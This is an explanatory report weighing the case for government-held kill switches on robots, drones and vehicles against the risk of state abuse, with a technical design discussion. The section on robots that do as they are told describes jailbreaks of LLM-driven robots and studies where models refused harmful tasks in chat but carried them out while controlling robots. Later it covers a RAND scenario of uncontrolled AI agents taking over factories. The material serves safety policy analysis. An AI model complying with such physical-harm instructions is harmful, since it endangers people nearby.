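# Government-held kill switches in machines that can harm people: the safety case and the risk of abuse by the state

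## What is a government-held kill switch, and which machines would carry one?

A government-held kill switch is a built-in mechanism that lets a public authority stop a machine that somebody else owns. The proposal would legally require one in machines that can injure or kill people, such as robots, drones, road vehicles and perhaps weapons. Suppose an attacker sends a malicious software update to several thousand delivery robots in a large city. The robots start driving into pedestrians and blocking ambulances, and the company that runs them has lost control of its servers. With a kill switch, an agency could broadcast a stop command without the company's help. Each robot would check that the command was genuine, then brake and stay put.

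Supporters say a public authority with this power could halt hijacked, stolen or rogue machines before they do mass harm. Critics say the same power would let the state disarm or command everyone else's machines, and that the proposal does not protect people if the government itself turns hostile.

### Stopping a machine and changing it

A *kill switch* is a built-in way to stop a machine on command, whatever its owner or user wants. The *holder* is the person or body whose authorisation triggers the switch. A *covered machine* is one that the rule requires to have the switch. *Hijacking* means taking control of a machine without its owner's consent.

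The holder of a kill switch need not be the one who sends the command. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a briefing from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses the term "intervention owner" for whoever has technical control of a switch and can carry out a shutdown order, who may be neither the developer nor the owner of the technology. If a law requires a robot maker to send the stop command whenever an agency orders it, the agency is the holder, even though the maker operates the switch.

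In the example, stopping the robots leaves several thousand of them idle on the city's pavements with the attacker's software still installed. Someone has to replace that software before the robots can go back to work. This is the main reason for also giving the authority an *update power*, the ability to change a machine's software remotely.

The power to stop a machine is much narrower than the power to update it. A stop command carries roughly one bit of information, whether to run or not. An update is a new program, which can make the machine do anything its motors and sensors allow, such as return to its depot, refuse to enter a certain district, follow a particular person or drive into a crowd. Anyone who can update a machine can also stop it, by telling it to do nothing, but a kill switch cannot reprogram a machine. A hostile holder with only a kill switch can still take machines away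 from the people who depend on them. This is dangerous if the machine is an ambulance or a drone in mid-air, and worse if the holder picks whose machines to stop. If the holder can also send updates, they can make the machines attack their owners.

A rule can grant the power to shut down a machine without granting the power to change its software. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the research organisation RAND, lists example rules that do roughly this. Robots would carry wireless receivers that can put them into a safe shutdown, but would accept new software only while at rest and plugged into an authorised charging station. The same list includes an encrypted wireless channel through which authorised people could steer a robot away from danger, much as air traffic controllers direct pilots. Steering falls between the other two powers, because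 the people who hold it cannot rewrite the robot's software but can send the robot somewhere its owner does not want it to go.

### The candidate machines

Physical machines, unlike chatbots, can "hit, cut, bump, maim, attack" (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025, *Embodied AI*). They vary widely in how badly they can hurt people and in who owns them.

| Machine | Harm that one machine can do | Typical owners |
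|---|---|---|
| Delivery and warehouse robots | Low-speed collisions, blocked roads and exits | Fleet operators and robot rental firms |
| Humanoid robots | Depends on the tools and objects within reach | Mostly companies |
| Four-legged robots | Can carry a tool or an explosive over rough ground | Industrial firms, rescue services, police, armies |
| Drones | Injury by impact; far more if large or carrying explosives | Hobbyists, farmers, delivery firms, police, armies |
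| Road vehicles | A car can kill several people, a loaded truck many more | Households, hauliers, taxi fleets |
| Weapons with onboard electronics | Killing is their purpose | Mostly armed forces |

How much a built-in switch would add depends partly on who owns the machines. Robots for transport and logistics are increasingly rented, under contracts the industry calls "robots as a service", and this is already the dominant arrangement in the United States. An agency that wants to stop a rented fleet can often go to one supplier, provided that the supplier still controls the fleet. Cars belong to millions of households and small drones to many individual buyers, so an agency may have no single owner to contact.

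Some of these machines belong to governments. *Department of Homeland Security Seeking Humanoid Robots to Patrol Southern Border* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that US officials were meeting humanoid robot companies, though any contracts were still a long way off. A rule that covered only civilian machines would leave robots like these running when a kill switch stopped the civilian ones.

### Where to draw the line

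Cars and farm robots can kill, yet few people have either in mind when they call for a kill switch on dangerous robots. The obvious tests for what counts as dangerous produce quite different lists of machines.

A government could decide which machines must carry a kill switch by their kinetic energy (½*mv*²). A 1,500-kilogram car at 50 kilometres per hour has about 145,000 joules. A 70-kilogram humanoid walking at two metres per second has 140 joules, around a thousandth as much. An energy threshold would cover every car and tractor but miss nearly every humanoid, even though a humanoid can pick up a knife or open a gas valve.

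Vermeer and colleagues put more weight on versatility. They argue that general-purpose robots present greater risks than specialised ones because a hijacker can do more with them. A hacked humanoid, for example, is much more of a threat than a hacked robot vacuum cleaner. Versatility is a sensible way to rank household robots by risk, but it works less well for trucks, which are highly specialised and can easily kill people. The RAND team therefore suggest separate, narrower bans for certain specialised machines, such as large autonomous drones. They also think the rules should depend on the setting, so a robot that is acceptable in an office might not be acceptable in a military command centre.

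A definition could also be based on how intelligent the machine is. In 2017, the European Parliament proposed defining "smart robots" by features such as autonomy, learning and the ability to adapt to their surroundings. A vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a flat would fit that description fairly well, but it would exclude an ordinary internet-connected car with a human driver, even if an attacker could disable the car's brakes.

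The city example suggests a better test, which is whether someone can command the machine remotely. A farm robot with no radio can crush a farmer, but nobody can hijack ten thousand of them in one night. The covered machines would be those that can do serious harm and also accept commands or software remotely. This is probably the most defensible boundary for a measure against mass hijacking, though it includes a great many modern cars. Requiring a remote switch on a machine that has no connection would add one, which attackers could then use. Akalin and Giaretta (2026) make a related argument in *From Chat Control to Robot Control* about a European Union proposal on scanning private messages, which they think could extend to care robots and telepresence robots. They argue that monitoring systems that exist because of the law can also act as backdoors for other people.

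### How many machines there are

The scheme could cover thousands of machines or hundreds of millions, depending on which kinds it includes. The largest well-documented group is industrial robots. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* reports a record stock of 5 million in 2025, up 9% from the year before, with more than 600,000 new installations. Most of these robots are poor candidates for a government switch because they are largely arms and similar equipment that work at a fixed spot inside a factory, where they endanger the worker beside them and almost nobody else.

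The machines that move among people are fewer. The federation's release of 30 September 2026, carried by LiveNews.co.nz as *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), puts worldwide sales of professional service robots at almost 250,000 in 2025, including 117,500 for transport and logistics. Sales of full-size humanoids (taller than 140 centimetres) were only about 7,000 that year, and humanoids in current use often need a remote human operator. More machines are in service than these annual sales figures show, but a switch on humanoids alone would still cover very little at present.

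Figures for drones are much less precise. Vermeer and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that "millions of robots" were in use worldwide, counting drones, self-driving cars and household robots together. Their estimates draw on market and sales data, including drone sales, but sales figures do not show how many drones still fly. Road vehicles outnumber all of these groups combined, so including or excluding cars would affect the size of the scheme more than any decision about robots.

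### Three things that are easy to confuse with it

Many machines already have an emergency stop. The Californian company Satyress is developing a six-foot, four-legged rescue robot that can carry chainsaws. *Terrifying Rescue Robot Comes With Instructions To ‘Kill It’* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) reports that brakes and locking pins immobilise the robot if its systems fail, and that the company tells the public they can stop it by piercing its air tanks. European law requires that a human overseer be able to interrupt a high-risk AI system with a "stop" button or a similar procedure, a duty quoted in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025). These stops are meant for people near the machine or in charge of it, and they don't give anyone power over a million other people's machines.

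A maker's remote control over its own products is closer to a government-held kill switch. A company that can send new software to its cars can generally find a way to stop them too, so it already holds a kill switch of sorts. Customers who distrust the company can buy from another, but a legal requirement on every maker would remove that option. The difference between company and state control is less clear when the police can ask the company to act. Schneier (2008), in *I've Seen the Future, and It Has a Kill Switch*, noted that OnStar, an in-car communications service, would soon let the police shut off a car's engine remotely. Whether the state holds the switch in such a case depends on whether the company is free to refuse.

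Most of the 2026 debate is about switches for AI models and data centres. The AI Kill Switch Act, a US bill of July 2026 that *The Law of Stop* (2026) discusses, concerns AI models, as do the data-centre switches proposed in AI 2040: Plan A, which *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* summarises. Public discussion confuses these switches with switches on robots. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, an article about stopping AI models and agents, quotes President Trump's assurance that people will always be able to halt such systems: "We'll have a little gear. Boom. 'I really don't like that robot.'" Shutting down a model in a data centre stops a robot only if the robot's control software runs remotely rather than on an onboard computer, and stopping a robot with its own onboard computer doesn't stop copies of the model elsewhere.

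### Where the idea came from

People often trace robot kill switches to the European Parliament. The process there began with *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (Delvaux, 2016), a draft report dated 31 May 2016. Mady Delvaux, a Socialist member from Luxembourg, wanted a legal framework to keep robots "in the service of humans". That year, researchers at Google DeepMind also proposed a "big red button" for interrupting an AI system that had begun a harmful sequence of actions. After the legal affairs committee backed Delvaux's report in January 2017, the AFP article *Robots need 'kill switches', warn Euro MPs* (2017) described the switch as a way for humans to shut down a robot at the smallest sign of danger. New Atlas' *EU to debate robot legal rights, mandatory "kill switches"* presented the switches as compulsory.

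The text the European Parliament (2017) adopted on 16 February was much milder. It mentions kill switches in one line of an annex, in a model "licence for designers" that is part of a voluntary code of conduct. Designers "should integrate obvious opt-out mechanisms (kill switches)" so far as reasonable design objectives allow. The line gives no public body the power to use them. The resolution also proposed an EU-wide register of advanced robots, possibly run by a European agency. A state would need that kind of register to stop particular machines, but Parliament proposed it for traceability.

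The stronger version, in which one central authority can stop all dangerous hardware, has no obvious founding text. The objection to it may be older than the proposal. In 2008 Schneier argued that giving some devices authority over others, such as letting police control cars and buses, would require "a nearly flawless hierarchical system of authority". Schneier asked who would get that authority, what would prevent its abuse and whether owners could override it. *The Case for Kill Switches in Military Weaponry*, published in Scientific American in 2014, made an early case for a central holder but dealt only with weapons. Its author, the law professor Jonathan Zittrain, suggested the UN Security Council as a possible holder. In 2025 the RAND paper extended the idea to civilian robots, with an "overwatch" authority that could take safe control of those that malfunction or are hijacked. The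 paper offers this as one of several example policies and leaves open who the authority would be.

Governments have since moved towards binding rules for robots, but not yet towards a government-held kill switch. On 2 December 2026 China's industry ministry proposed nine mandatory standards for humanoid robots. Stan (2026), in *Humanoid robot ethics standard*, reported that each robot would carry a tamper-proof identifier so that investigators can trace an incident to whoever is responsible. The plans include a one-touch switch, but it is for the user and turns off the robot's emotional mode. In the United States the debate is still mostly about AI models, and it raises questions similar to those Schneier raised about cars and phones. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, complained in October that lawmakers had left it dangerously unclear who activates the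 switch, what it shuts off and when using it is justified.

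## How would the switch work?

Stopping the hijacked delivery robots would take seven steps. An official decides to stop them, the holder signs an order, a network carries it, each robot checks it, the robot stops safely, it reports the stop, and later somebody allows it to restart. Most of the parts already exist in phones, computers and industrial plants. The main design question is what a robot should do when no order reaches it.

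### From the decision to the restart

The official first has to work out what to stop. Feldgoise and colleagues list what anyone ordering an AI system shut down would need to know: where the incident comes from, which intervention would end it with the least disruption, who controls that mechanism and how to contact them, and how to check that it worked. The same questions apply to robots. If the attacker is steering the robots from the company's servers, disconnecting the servers may be enough. If malicious software is already on the robots, the agency has to stop the robots themselves. It could stop one model in one city, if it knows which machines those are, or every robot of every make. The broad order is quicker to write, but it also stops the robots that carry medicines around hospitals.

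The order can be a short file that lists the robots to stop, the kind of stop, a serial number and an expiry time. Anyone can send a file, so the robots need proof that the order came from the holder, which a *digital signature* provides. The holder has two mathematically linked numbers, called keys. It keeps the *private key* secret, and manufacturers put the *public key* into every robot. The holder's computer combines the order with the private key to produce the signature, a long number attached to the file. A robot can use the public key to check that the signature fits the order, but nobody can use the public key to make a new signature. If someone alters even one character of the order, the signature no longer fits.

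A thief who takes a robot apart and reads its public key still can't issue orders, because orders must be signed with the private key. Someone who copies the private key can stop every robot, which makes that key an obvious target. A valid signature proves only that somebody with access to the private key approved the order, not that the order was lawful or sensible.

An attacker could record a genuine order and broadcast it again a month later. Each order therefore carries a serial number, and each robot stores the number of the last order it accepted and rejects any order whose number is not higher.

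The order can travel over mobile networks, satellites or ordinary radio. It doesn't much matter who carries it, because changing the order invalidates its digital signature. Some robots will still miss it because they are in a lift or a basement, or because someone is jamming the signal.

A robot that accepts the order stops and then sends a confirmation signed with its own private key. The confirmation gives the order's serial number and the robot's software version. If no confirmation comes, the agency can't tell whether the robot has a flat battery, has lost its connection or is still under the attacker's control. Confirmations can also be faked. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in schemes that check where an AI chip is. An owner who can read the chip's private key can load it onto another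 chip, which then answers from a different place. Someone who had extracted the robots' keys could report them all as parked while they were still driving.

Before the robots restart, the maker replaces the attacker's software, each robot sends a signed report of what it is now running, and the holder signs a release order with a higher serial number. A holder who never signs the release keeps the robot stopped, which in effect confiscates it.

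### Protecting the check inside the machine

All of this assumes that the robot runs the program that checks the order. Computers already have a defence called *secure boot*. When the machine switches on, a small program fixed in the chip at the factory runs first. It checks that the manufacturer has signed the main software, and if the signature is missing or wrong, the machine does not start.

Old software with a known security hole still carries a genuine signature. Secure boot therefore needs *rollback protection*, a counter that can only go up and that records the oldest version the machine may run. Some chips implement it with microscopic fuses, which nobody can restore once they are burned.

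In the city example, if the robots had secure boot and the malicious update still installed, the attacker must have obtained the maker's signature, because secure boot accepts any software that carries it. The attacker can then delete the stop-order check if it is part of the same software. A kill switch meant for hijacked machines should therefore run on a separate small chip that the maker's ordinary updates cannot change, with its own radio receiver and a direct connection to the brakes or the motor power. This adds cost and makes a flaw in the chip hard to repair.

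People can also attack the hardware directly. O'Gara and colleagues sort the defences by how much they achieve. Breaking *tamper-proof* hardware is beyond the means of any relevant attacker, while breaking *tamper-resistant* hardware is beyond the means of only some. *Tamper-evident* hardware lets an inspector see quickly that someone has interfered with it. *Tamper-respondent* hardware reacts to interference, for example by erasing its keys when someone opens the case.

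How much physical protection a robot needs depends on the attacker. It does little against someone who hijacks ten thousand robots over the internet, because they never touch the machines. It matters more against an owner who wants to remove the switch from their own drone and has the tools and plenty of time. A scheme meant to stop mass hijacking could tolerate quite a few such owners, and strong tamper responses can disable machines by mistake. If each machine's sensor gave one false alarm every ten years, a fleet of a million robots would lose about 270 a day. False alarms would probably be more frequent in robots that fall over and bump into doors.

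### Stop commands and expiring permissions

In the design described so far, the robot runs until it receives a stop command. The agency's equipment can therefore break down for a week without affecting the robot, as long as there is no emergency. The weakness is that the robot also keeps running if a stop command is jammed, because it cannot detect the difference between a jammed command and no command.

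The alternative is an *expiring permission*, a signed authorisation that the machine must renew regularly to keep running. An attacker who jams the signal only blocks the renewals, so the machine still stops. The agency doesn't have to find or contact the machine, since it can refuse the next renewal and wait. But if the service that issues permissions fails, properly working machines will also stop as their permissions expire.

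The most detailed designs for such a switch come from proposals to control AI chips. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, describes offline licensing, in which a chip does no work without an unused licence from a regulator. The licence is a signed file that specifies the chip it is for, the licence's serial number and how many clock cycles (the basic ticks of a processor) the chip may run. Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which last just under eight days at 1.5 billion cycles a second.

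When the chip starts up, it looks in its memory for a licence and checks that:

- the device number in the licence matches its own;
- the serial number is higher than any it has used before;
- the allowance is a reasonable number, for example not negative;
- the signature matches the regulator's public key.

If the licence passes, the chip records the serial number as used and adds the allowance to a meter. The meter counts down while the chip works. At zero the chip halts and checks for another licence. If there is none, it stays halted. To shut down a stolen or smuggled chip, the regulator stops issuing licences for it.

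The devices don't need an internet connection for any of this. The owner can send in the device numbers through a website or by email and load the licences by hand. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) adds that licences could arrive on physical media, and describes the scheme as a "controllable pause button" for hardware already in use. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) suggests that the regulator could renew the licences while the chip's producer administers them, and that an expired licence could slow the chip down instead of stopping it.

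The design would need several changes for robots. Petrie's licences limit how long a chip runs but have no expiry date. Switching the chip off forfeits the rest of the current licence, but a licence the chip hasn't started using stays valid. A thief could store a robot with an unused licence for a year and then run it. A robot's licence should expire on a set date, which requires a clock that an attacker can't turn back.

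Another obstacle is that the chip must remember which licences it has used. Petrie suggests recording them in the same kind of one-way fuses that prevent rollback, but a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. A robot that renews its licence daily would use 3,650 licences in ten years. Petrie's fallback suits robots better. The chip sends a request containing a random number and accepts only a signed reply to that request, so old replies can't be reused.

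Petrie would also let chips store several licences, so that a late delivery doesn't interrupt work, but warns that owners could stockpile them. A robot holding seven daily permissions can run for a week after the agency cuts it off.

The biggest difference is that Petrie's scheme treats the chip's owner as the attacker. It stores the regulator's public key in software that the manufacturer signs, so anyone who obtained the manufacturer's signing key could replace the regulator's key. That may be an acceptable risk for export controls, but the robot hijacker used the same weakness.

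Chip licences remain largely a proposal. Petrie estimated that a rough version would take about three months to develop and a more robust version about six, since Nvidia's H100 chip appears to have the necessary security features. But Sastry and colleagues called such enforcement "highly speculative". O'Gara and colleagues pointed to a commercial precedent, Intel On Demand, which makes customers buy licences to unlock some functions of a chip.

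The best-known bill on the subject in the US Congress, the Chip Security Act, asks for much less. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a version that would require exported chips to have some means of verifying whether smugglers have diverted them, such as audits or location signals. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that defends the bill, says location checks do not create kill switches. The US chip industry's association called the tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", but a congressman said Nvidia's representatives had told him the company could do it (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026).

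### How long should a permission last?

Suppose there are one million robots, each with a permission that lasts 24 hours, and the renewals are spread evenly over the day. The agency sends a stop command that reaches 90% of them, and at the same moment it stops issuing renewals. The other 100,000 robots keep running until their permissions expire. Some have a minute left and some have almost a full day, so the average is 12 hours:

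100,000 robots × 12 hours = 1.2 million robot-hours

The two mechanisms work much better together than separately. A stop command alone would leave those 100,000 robots running until someone caught them or their batteries died. With only expiring permissions, all one million would run for 12 hours on average, or 12 million robot-hours in total.

Shorter permissions cut the 1.2 million figure in proportion, but they make an outage of the issuing service worse. The table compares that reduction with the effect of a six-hour outage on an ordinary day, when all one million robots are healthy.

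| Permission length | Robot-hours run by the 100,000 missed robots | Healthy robots halted by a six-hour outage | Robot-hours of work lost in the outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50,000 | 1,000,000 | 5.5 million |
| 24 hours | 1.2 million | 250,000 | 750,000 |
| 7 days | 8.4 million | about 36,000 | about 107,000 |
| 30 days | 36 million | about 8,300 | 25,000 |

Renewing early softens this trade-off. If each robot renews its 24-hour permission every 12 hours, it always has at least 12 hours left, so a six-hour outage stops no robots. But the missed robots now have between 12 and 24 hours left, or 18 on average, so they run for 1.8 million robot-hours. That looks worthwhile if outages are more common than mass hijackings, which they almost certainly would be.

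These figures measure how long robots keep running, not how many people they hurt. Small drones run out of battery in well under an hour, so the calculation overstates the danger from them. The robots the switch fails to stop may also be the most dangerous ones, if an attacker has disabled their receivers.

A larger problem is that permissions long enough to be practical expire too slowly to do much against a sudden attack. Robots that drive into pedestrians do much of their harm in the first few minutes, and even a one-hour permission leaves a missed robot running for half an hour on average. A five-minute permission would be fast enough to help, but the machine would then stop in every long tunnel. Expiring permissions are still a good way to end a long incident or make a stolen robot useless.

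### What counts as a safe stop

A delivery robot on a pavement can usually stop safely by braking, but other machines are harder to stop safely. A designer can cut the power at once, slow the machine before cutting it, or hold the machine still with the power on, and each method is dangerous for some machines.

A drone with rotors falls if it loses power. From 100 metres, a two-kilogram drone would reach the ground in about four and a half seconds with nearly 2,000 joules of energy, ignoring air resistance. That is around 14 times the energy of the walking humanoid in the earlier comparison. To stop safely, the drone has to land somewhere that is clear of people and within reach on its remaining battery. Hovering uses up the battery and only delays the landing. But if the drone is carrying a bomb towards a stadium, cutting its power over an empty field may be the least bad option.

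If a car travelling at 110 kilometres per hour on a motorway halts in its lane, it is likely to cause a crash behind it. Slowing gently, at two metres per second squared, takes about 15 seconds and 230 metres, which a self-driving car could use to reach the hard shoulder. If a person is driving, it is usually safer to let the journey finish and prevent the car from starting again, because cutting the engine can also remove the power assistance for the steering and brakes. But if a hijacker is steering a lorry at a crowd, the lorry should brake as hard as it can.

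If a robot lifting a patient loses motor power, the patient falls unless something holds the arms, and if every joint locks, the patient is left hanging in the air. The robot should lower the patient onto the nearest bed or chair, let go and then shut down. If it can't, it should hold the patient with its brakes and let a nurse lower them by hand. Locking pins like those on Satyress' rescue robot would prevent a fall but would need a manual release.

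The right way to stop depends on the emergency as well as the machine. The maker could program a safe stop for each situation, and whoever sends the order could specify whether the machine should stop immediately or at the next safe moment. If a robot runs on expiring permissions, it can plan around the expiry time. It could take off or pick up a patient only if the permission will outlast the task.

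A gentler stop needs more software. A separate safety chip can cut the power to a motor without relying on the hijacked computer, but landing a drone takes sensors and a flight program. Feldgoise and colleagues note that refineries and chemical plants have dedicated safety systems that halt a process when conditions become hazardous. The equivalent for a drone would be a second small autopilot, which adds weight and cost. Makers of cheap drones would be tempted to fit the simple power cut instead.

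### The lock on nuclear weapons

The best-known lock controlled by a higher authority is the *permissive action link* on nuclear weapons. The US Department of Defense's handbook chapter *Nuclear Surety* defines it as a device that prevents arming or launching until someone enters a prescribed code. *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (Bellovin, 2004) says the device guards against threats including enemy countries, terrorists, rogue or pressured American troops, and America's own allies, and that the allies were the original reason for it. Before the locks were introduced, American inspectors in Europe had found armed nuclear weapons on allied aircraft, with a foreign pilot in the cockpit and one young American sentry on the runway.

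A permissive action link keeps a weapon locked until it receives the right code, so a thief gains nothing by jamming the signal. A machine with a kill switch runs until it receives a stop command, which means jamming can keep it running. A permissive action link can prevent a missile from being launched, but it can't stop one after launch.

This kind of lock suits nuclear weapons because they spend nearly all their time in storage or on alert, so locking them interrupts no daily work. But a delivery robot works every day. If its permission expires every 24 hours, the robot in effect locks again each day, and whoever holds the code must keep sending it for as long as anyone wants to use the robot.

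The handbook describes two other devices that are closer to a kill switch, though neither is on every weapon. The *command disablement system* lets a person disable essential parts of a warhead without an explosion. The *active protection system* automatically damages or destroys critical components when it senses unauthorised access. The United States treats both as separate from the lock.

Sastry and colleagues cite permissive action links as a precedent for requiring several people to approve a dangerous action. The same requirement could restrain whoever holds a robot switch. The precedent is weaker on ownership, because the US government locks its own weapons, whereas most of the robots, cars and drones under a general kill-switch rule would belong to somebody else.

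## Which attacks could it stop?

The safety case for a government-held kill switch has five premises:

1. Machines that can seriously hurt people will be common.
2. Many of them will share software.
3. One flaw or malicious update will be able to turn many of them at once.
4. Their owners will not be able to react in time.
5. A central holder will.

The safety case depends on all five. If owners can stop their own machines, the government doesn't have to, and if officials are as slow as the owners, a government switch adds nothing. There is good evidence that machines of the same make share weaknesses and that one flaw can give an attacker access to a whole fleet, but much weaker evidence that a government could act fast enough.

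### RAND's version of the threat

Vermeer and colleagues at RAND warn that a single software update might put millions of robots under the control of an adversary equipped with AI. The attacker would find a vulnerability that many robots share, send malicious instructions through it, and use an AI to work out how each robot should carry them out.

The RAND team worries most about robots that can move around, handle objects and run a powerful AI model on board. A single software update would not enable a robot vacuum cleaner with a small processor to fight anyone. In September 2025, the team also treated the necessary AI as hypothetical, but that view has dated quickly. A year later, in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) had general-purpose AI models operate a two-armed robot. Such models usually run in data centres, so a hijacker with a good connection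 may not need a powerful computer on the robot.

Vermeer and colleagues sort the possible harms by attacker:

| Attacker | Intimidation | Violence | Considerable damage | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | Stalking, extortion | Isolated assaults | One mass-casualty event | None listed |
| Organised groups | Threats against rival groups | A series of assaults | A terror campaign | Several mass-casualty events |
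| Hostile states | Threats against leaders, staff and their families | A continuing campaign of violence | An insurgency that uses robots | General war |

The RAND team's most detailed example is an attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, in which some hijacked machines attack fuel storage while others block the roads and railways. About a million people live or work in the area, and the attack would disrupt a third of US container shipping. The team doesn't estimate how likely this is. The attack also requires explosives, which somebody has to obtain and load, and that gives the police other chances to stop the plot. An attack that used only the machines' own weight and speed would need less preparation and leave fewer clues, so a kill switch would add more protection against it.

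### One flaw, thousands of machines

Dangerous machines are already common if we include cars, but humanoid robots are still rare. The more interesting premises concern shared software. Security researchers tested these several times in 2026, without intending to support the case for kill switches.

Andreas Makris, a researcher in Germany, took control of Yarbo lawnmowers, which weigh over 200 pounds (about 90 kilograms) and have blades. Every mower had the same administrator password, so breaking into one gave access to all of them, according to SlashGear's *Attack Of The Killer Lawnmowers*. TechRadar's *Attack of the AI lawnmowers* put the number in the thousands. Makris steered one that was in the United States and nearly ran over a journalist, according to the OECD's *Hacker Exploits Security Flaws in Yarbo Robot Lawnmowers* (2026).

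The largest fleets that researchers opened in this way were much less dangerous. The software engineer Sammy Azdoufal wanted to drive a DJI robot vacuum cleaner with a game controller, and found that the login for one vacuum also worked on almost 7,000 others in 24 countries (TechCentral.ie, *Software engineer creates international security incident over vacuum cleaner control*, 2026). Azdoufal also got into what appeared to be all 68,000 active Eiliko toy robots, changed what one toy said, and said an attacker could do the same to every toy at once (TechSpot, *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots*, 2026).

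Humanoids have similar weaknesses. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre, 2025) found that all Unitree G1 humanoids shared the same built-in encryption keys. In August 2026, the researcher Olivier Laflamme published a way to take over a G1 by Bluetooth. Laflamme thinks that one hacked G1 could pass the attack to the next one in range, but tested this on only two robots in one room. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports that Unitree has largely fixed the problem.

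The same article summarises a new public database of robot flaws. Attackers could use 167 of the 255 robot-specific flaws over a network without a login or any action by the user. The database's compilers found confirmed fixes for only half of the 255. They also judged that 81 could seriously affect physical safety, though this figure is not a count of attacks.

This evidence supports the premise that one flaw can give an attacker control of many machines. But it comes from researchers' demonstrations, and controlling one machine out of thousands is easier than coordinating thousands to do harm. The flaws also mostly affect only one maker's machines. The Yarbo password works only on Yarbo mowers, so an attacker would need several flaws to control every robot in a city.

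A maker that still controls its servers can often stop an attack without government help. Shark's robot vacuums had a flaw that let one vacuum send commands to others, and a researcher saw about 674,000 vacuums give the kind of reply linked to the command feature. The company fixed the flaw on its servers, so owners didn't have to install anything. A government switch adds the most protection when the maker has lost control, reacts too slowly or is itself the attacker.

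### Robots that do as they are told

Many new robots are directed by an AI model that takes instructions in ordinary language, so an attacker can sometimes try to talk the model into something dangerous without breaking in. *It's Surprisingly Easy to Jailbreak LLM-Driven Robots* (Choi) reports that researchers did this in 2024 with 100% success on the robots they tested. *AI robots can go rogue* (Barez, 2026) describes a later trial in which text alone led a commercial robot dog to pick out crowds as places for a bomb.

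Newer experiments suggest that trickery is often unnecessary. Sun and colleagues gave leading AI models five dangerous tasks, such as stabbing a baby doll or putting a lithium power bank into a pot of water. The models refused 73% of the requests in text-only conversations. When six of the models controlled a real robot by directing its grippers, they refused in only 18% of 612 trials. Three of the six also controlled the robot's joints directly in a separate set of 252 trials, and refused in 41%. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every request in text but none while controlling the real robot.

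The transcripts show that the model failed most often because it misidentified the object and never noticed the danger. In other trials it named the object correctly but didn't consider what would happen next, and in a few it understood the action and went ahead. *Inspect Robots* (2026) used four of the same tasks and reports that no model refused any of them more than 5% of the time, except the task of harming the doll.

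*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested harmless-sounding instructions in dangerous scenes, such as tidying away a knife when the only free space is a child's toy box. Across six models and 11,480 episodes, the models did the hazardous thing in 14% of dangerous scenes in chat and 47% when controlling a simulated arm. In 73% of the unsafe episodes, the model pointed out the hazard before acting anyway. The models also gave in to an insistent operator about twice as often when controlling the arm.

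The rise came entirely from the three open-weight models, which anyone can download. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for example, went from 2% to 80%. Alt found no measurable rise in the three proprietary models, but the proprietary models that Sun and colleagues tested became much less careful when they controlled a robot. The two studies used different tasks, and Alt's models used simple commands like "pick" and "pour" instead of steering the grippers, but these differences may not explain the whole gap.

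Training can remove much of the problem. In *HazardArena* (2026), a real robot arm that had learned only safe tasks completed about 40% of closely matched hazardous ones. After training that included refusals, it completed 0.4% of them and still did the safe tasks as well as before.

Refusal training protects people from a careless or malicious user, but not from a hijacker who can replace the robot's software with a model that never refuses. A central kill switch could stop a hijacked fleet, but it can do little about one robot that puts a pressurised can on a hot burner, because the harm takes seconds and no agency would hear about it until afterwards. Barez recommends a physical emergency brake on the robot itself for failures of this kind.

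The experiments support the case for a central switch in one respect. Several makers may build their robots around the same AI model, so an instruction that misleads one robot might mislead all of them. The attacker would still need a way to deliver that instruction to thousands of robots at once.

### Could a government react faster than the owners?

An owner has to be awake and next to a robot mower to press its stop button, and a company with ten thousand delivery robots doesn't have ten thousand people to send after them. Attackers can also lock owners out. Modern Robotics & A.I. describes how a flaw in the Vision 60, a four-legged robot that armed forces use, lets someone on the local network disconnect the operator and prevent them from taking back control. So the premise that owners will be too slow looks right for large fleets and for attacks at night.

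It is much less clear that officials would be quicker. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey of security research on four-legged robots, proposes that defenders aim to isolate affected robots within 10 seconds of detecting an attack that spreads from robot to robot, with no more than one additional robot compromised in the first 30 seconds. Current designs treat each robot separately and have no coordinated way to quarantine a fleet.

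These times are so short because the number of infected robots can grow exponentially. Under the survey's rule, defenders must detect the attack before an infected robot has had time, on average, to infect another. If the number of infected robots doubles every minute, one becomes about a thousand in ten minutes. Bluetooth attacks would slow down sooner because the robots have to be near each other, but an attack through the maker's servers could reach the whole fleet immediately. No official can assess the evidence and sign an order in ten seconds, so software would have to issue the order, and it could stop thousands of healthy machines by mistake.

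*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise that shows what the officials might be doing in the meantime. RAND ran the two-hour scenario, called Robot Insurgency, four times, starting in spring 2025. The 50 participants played the cabinet-level committee that advises the US president on national security. Seventeen were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

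In the first half, a cyberattack on autonomous vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks are happening around the world, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second half, set a week later, investigators have traced the attack to AI agents that no one controls, and the agents are spreading and taking over factories.

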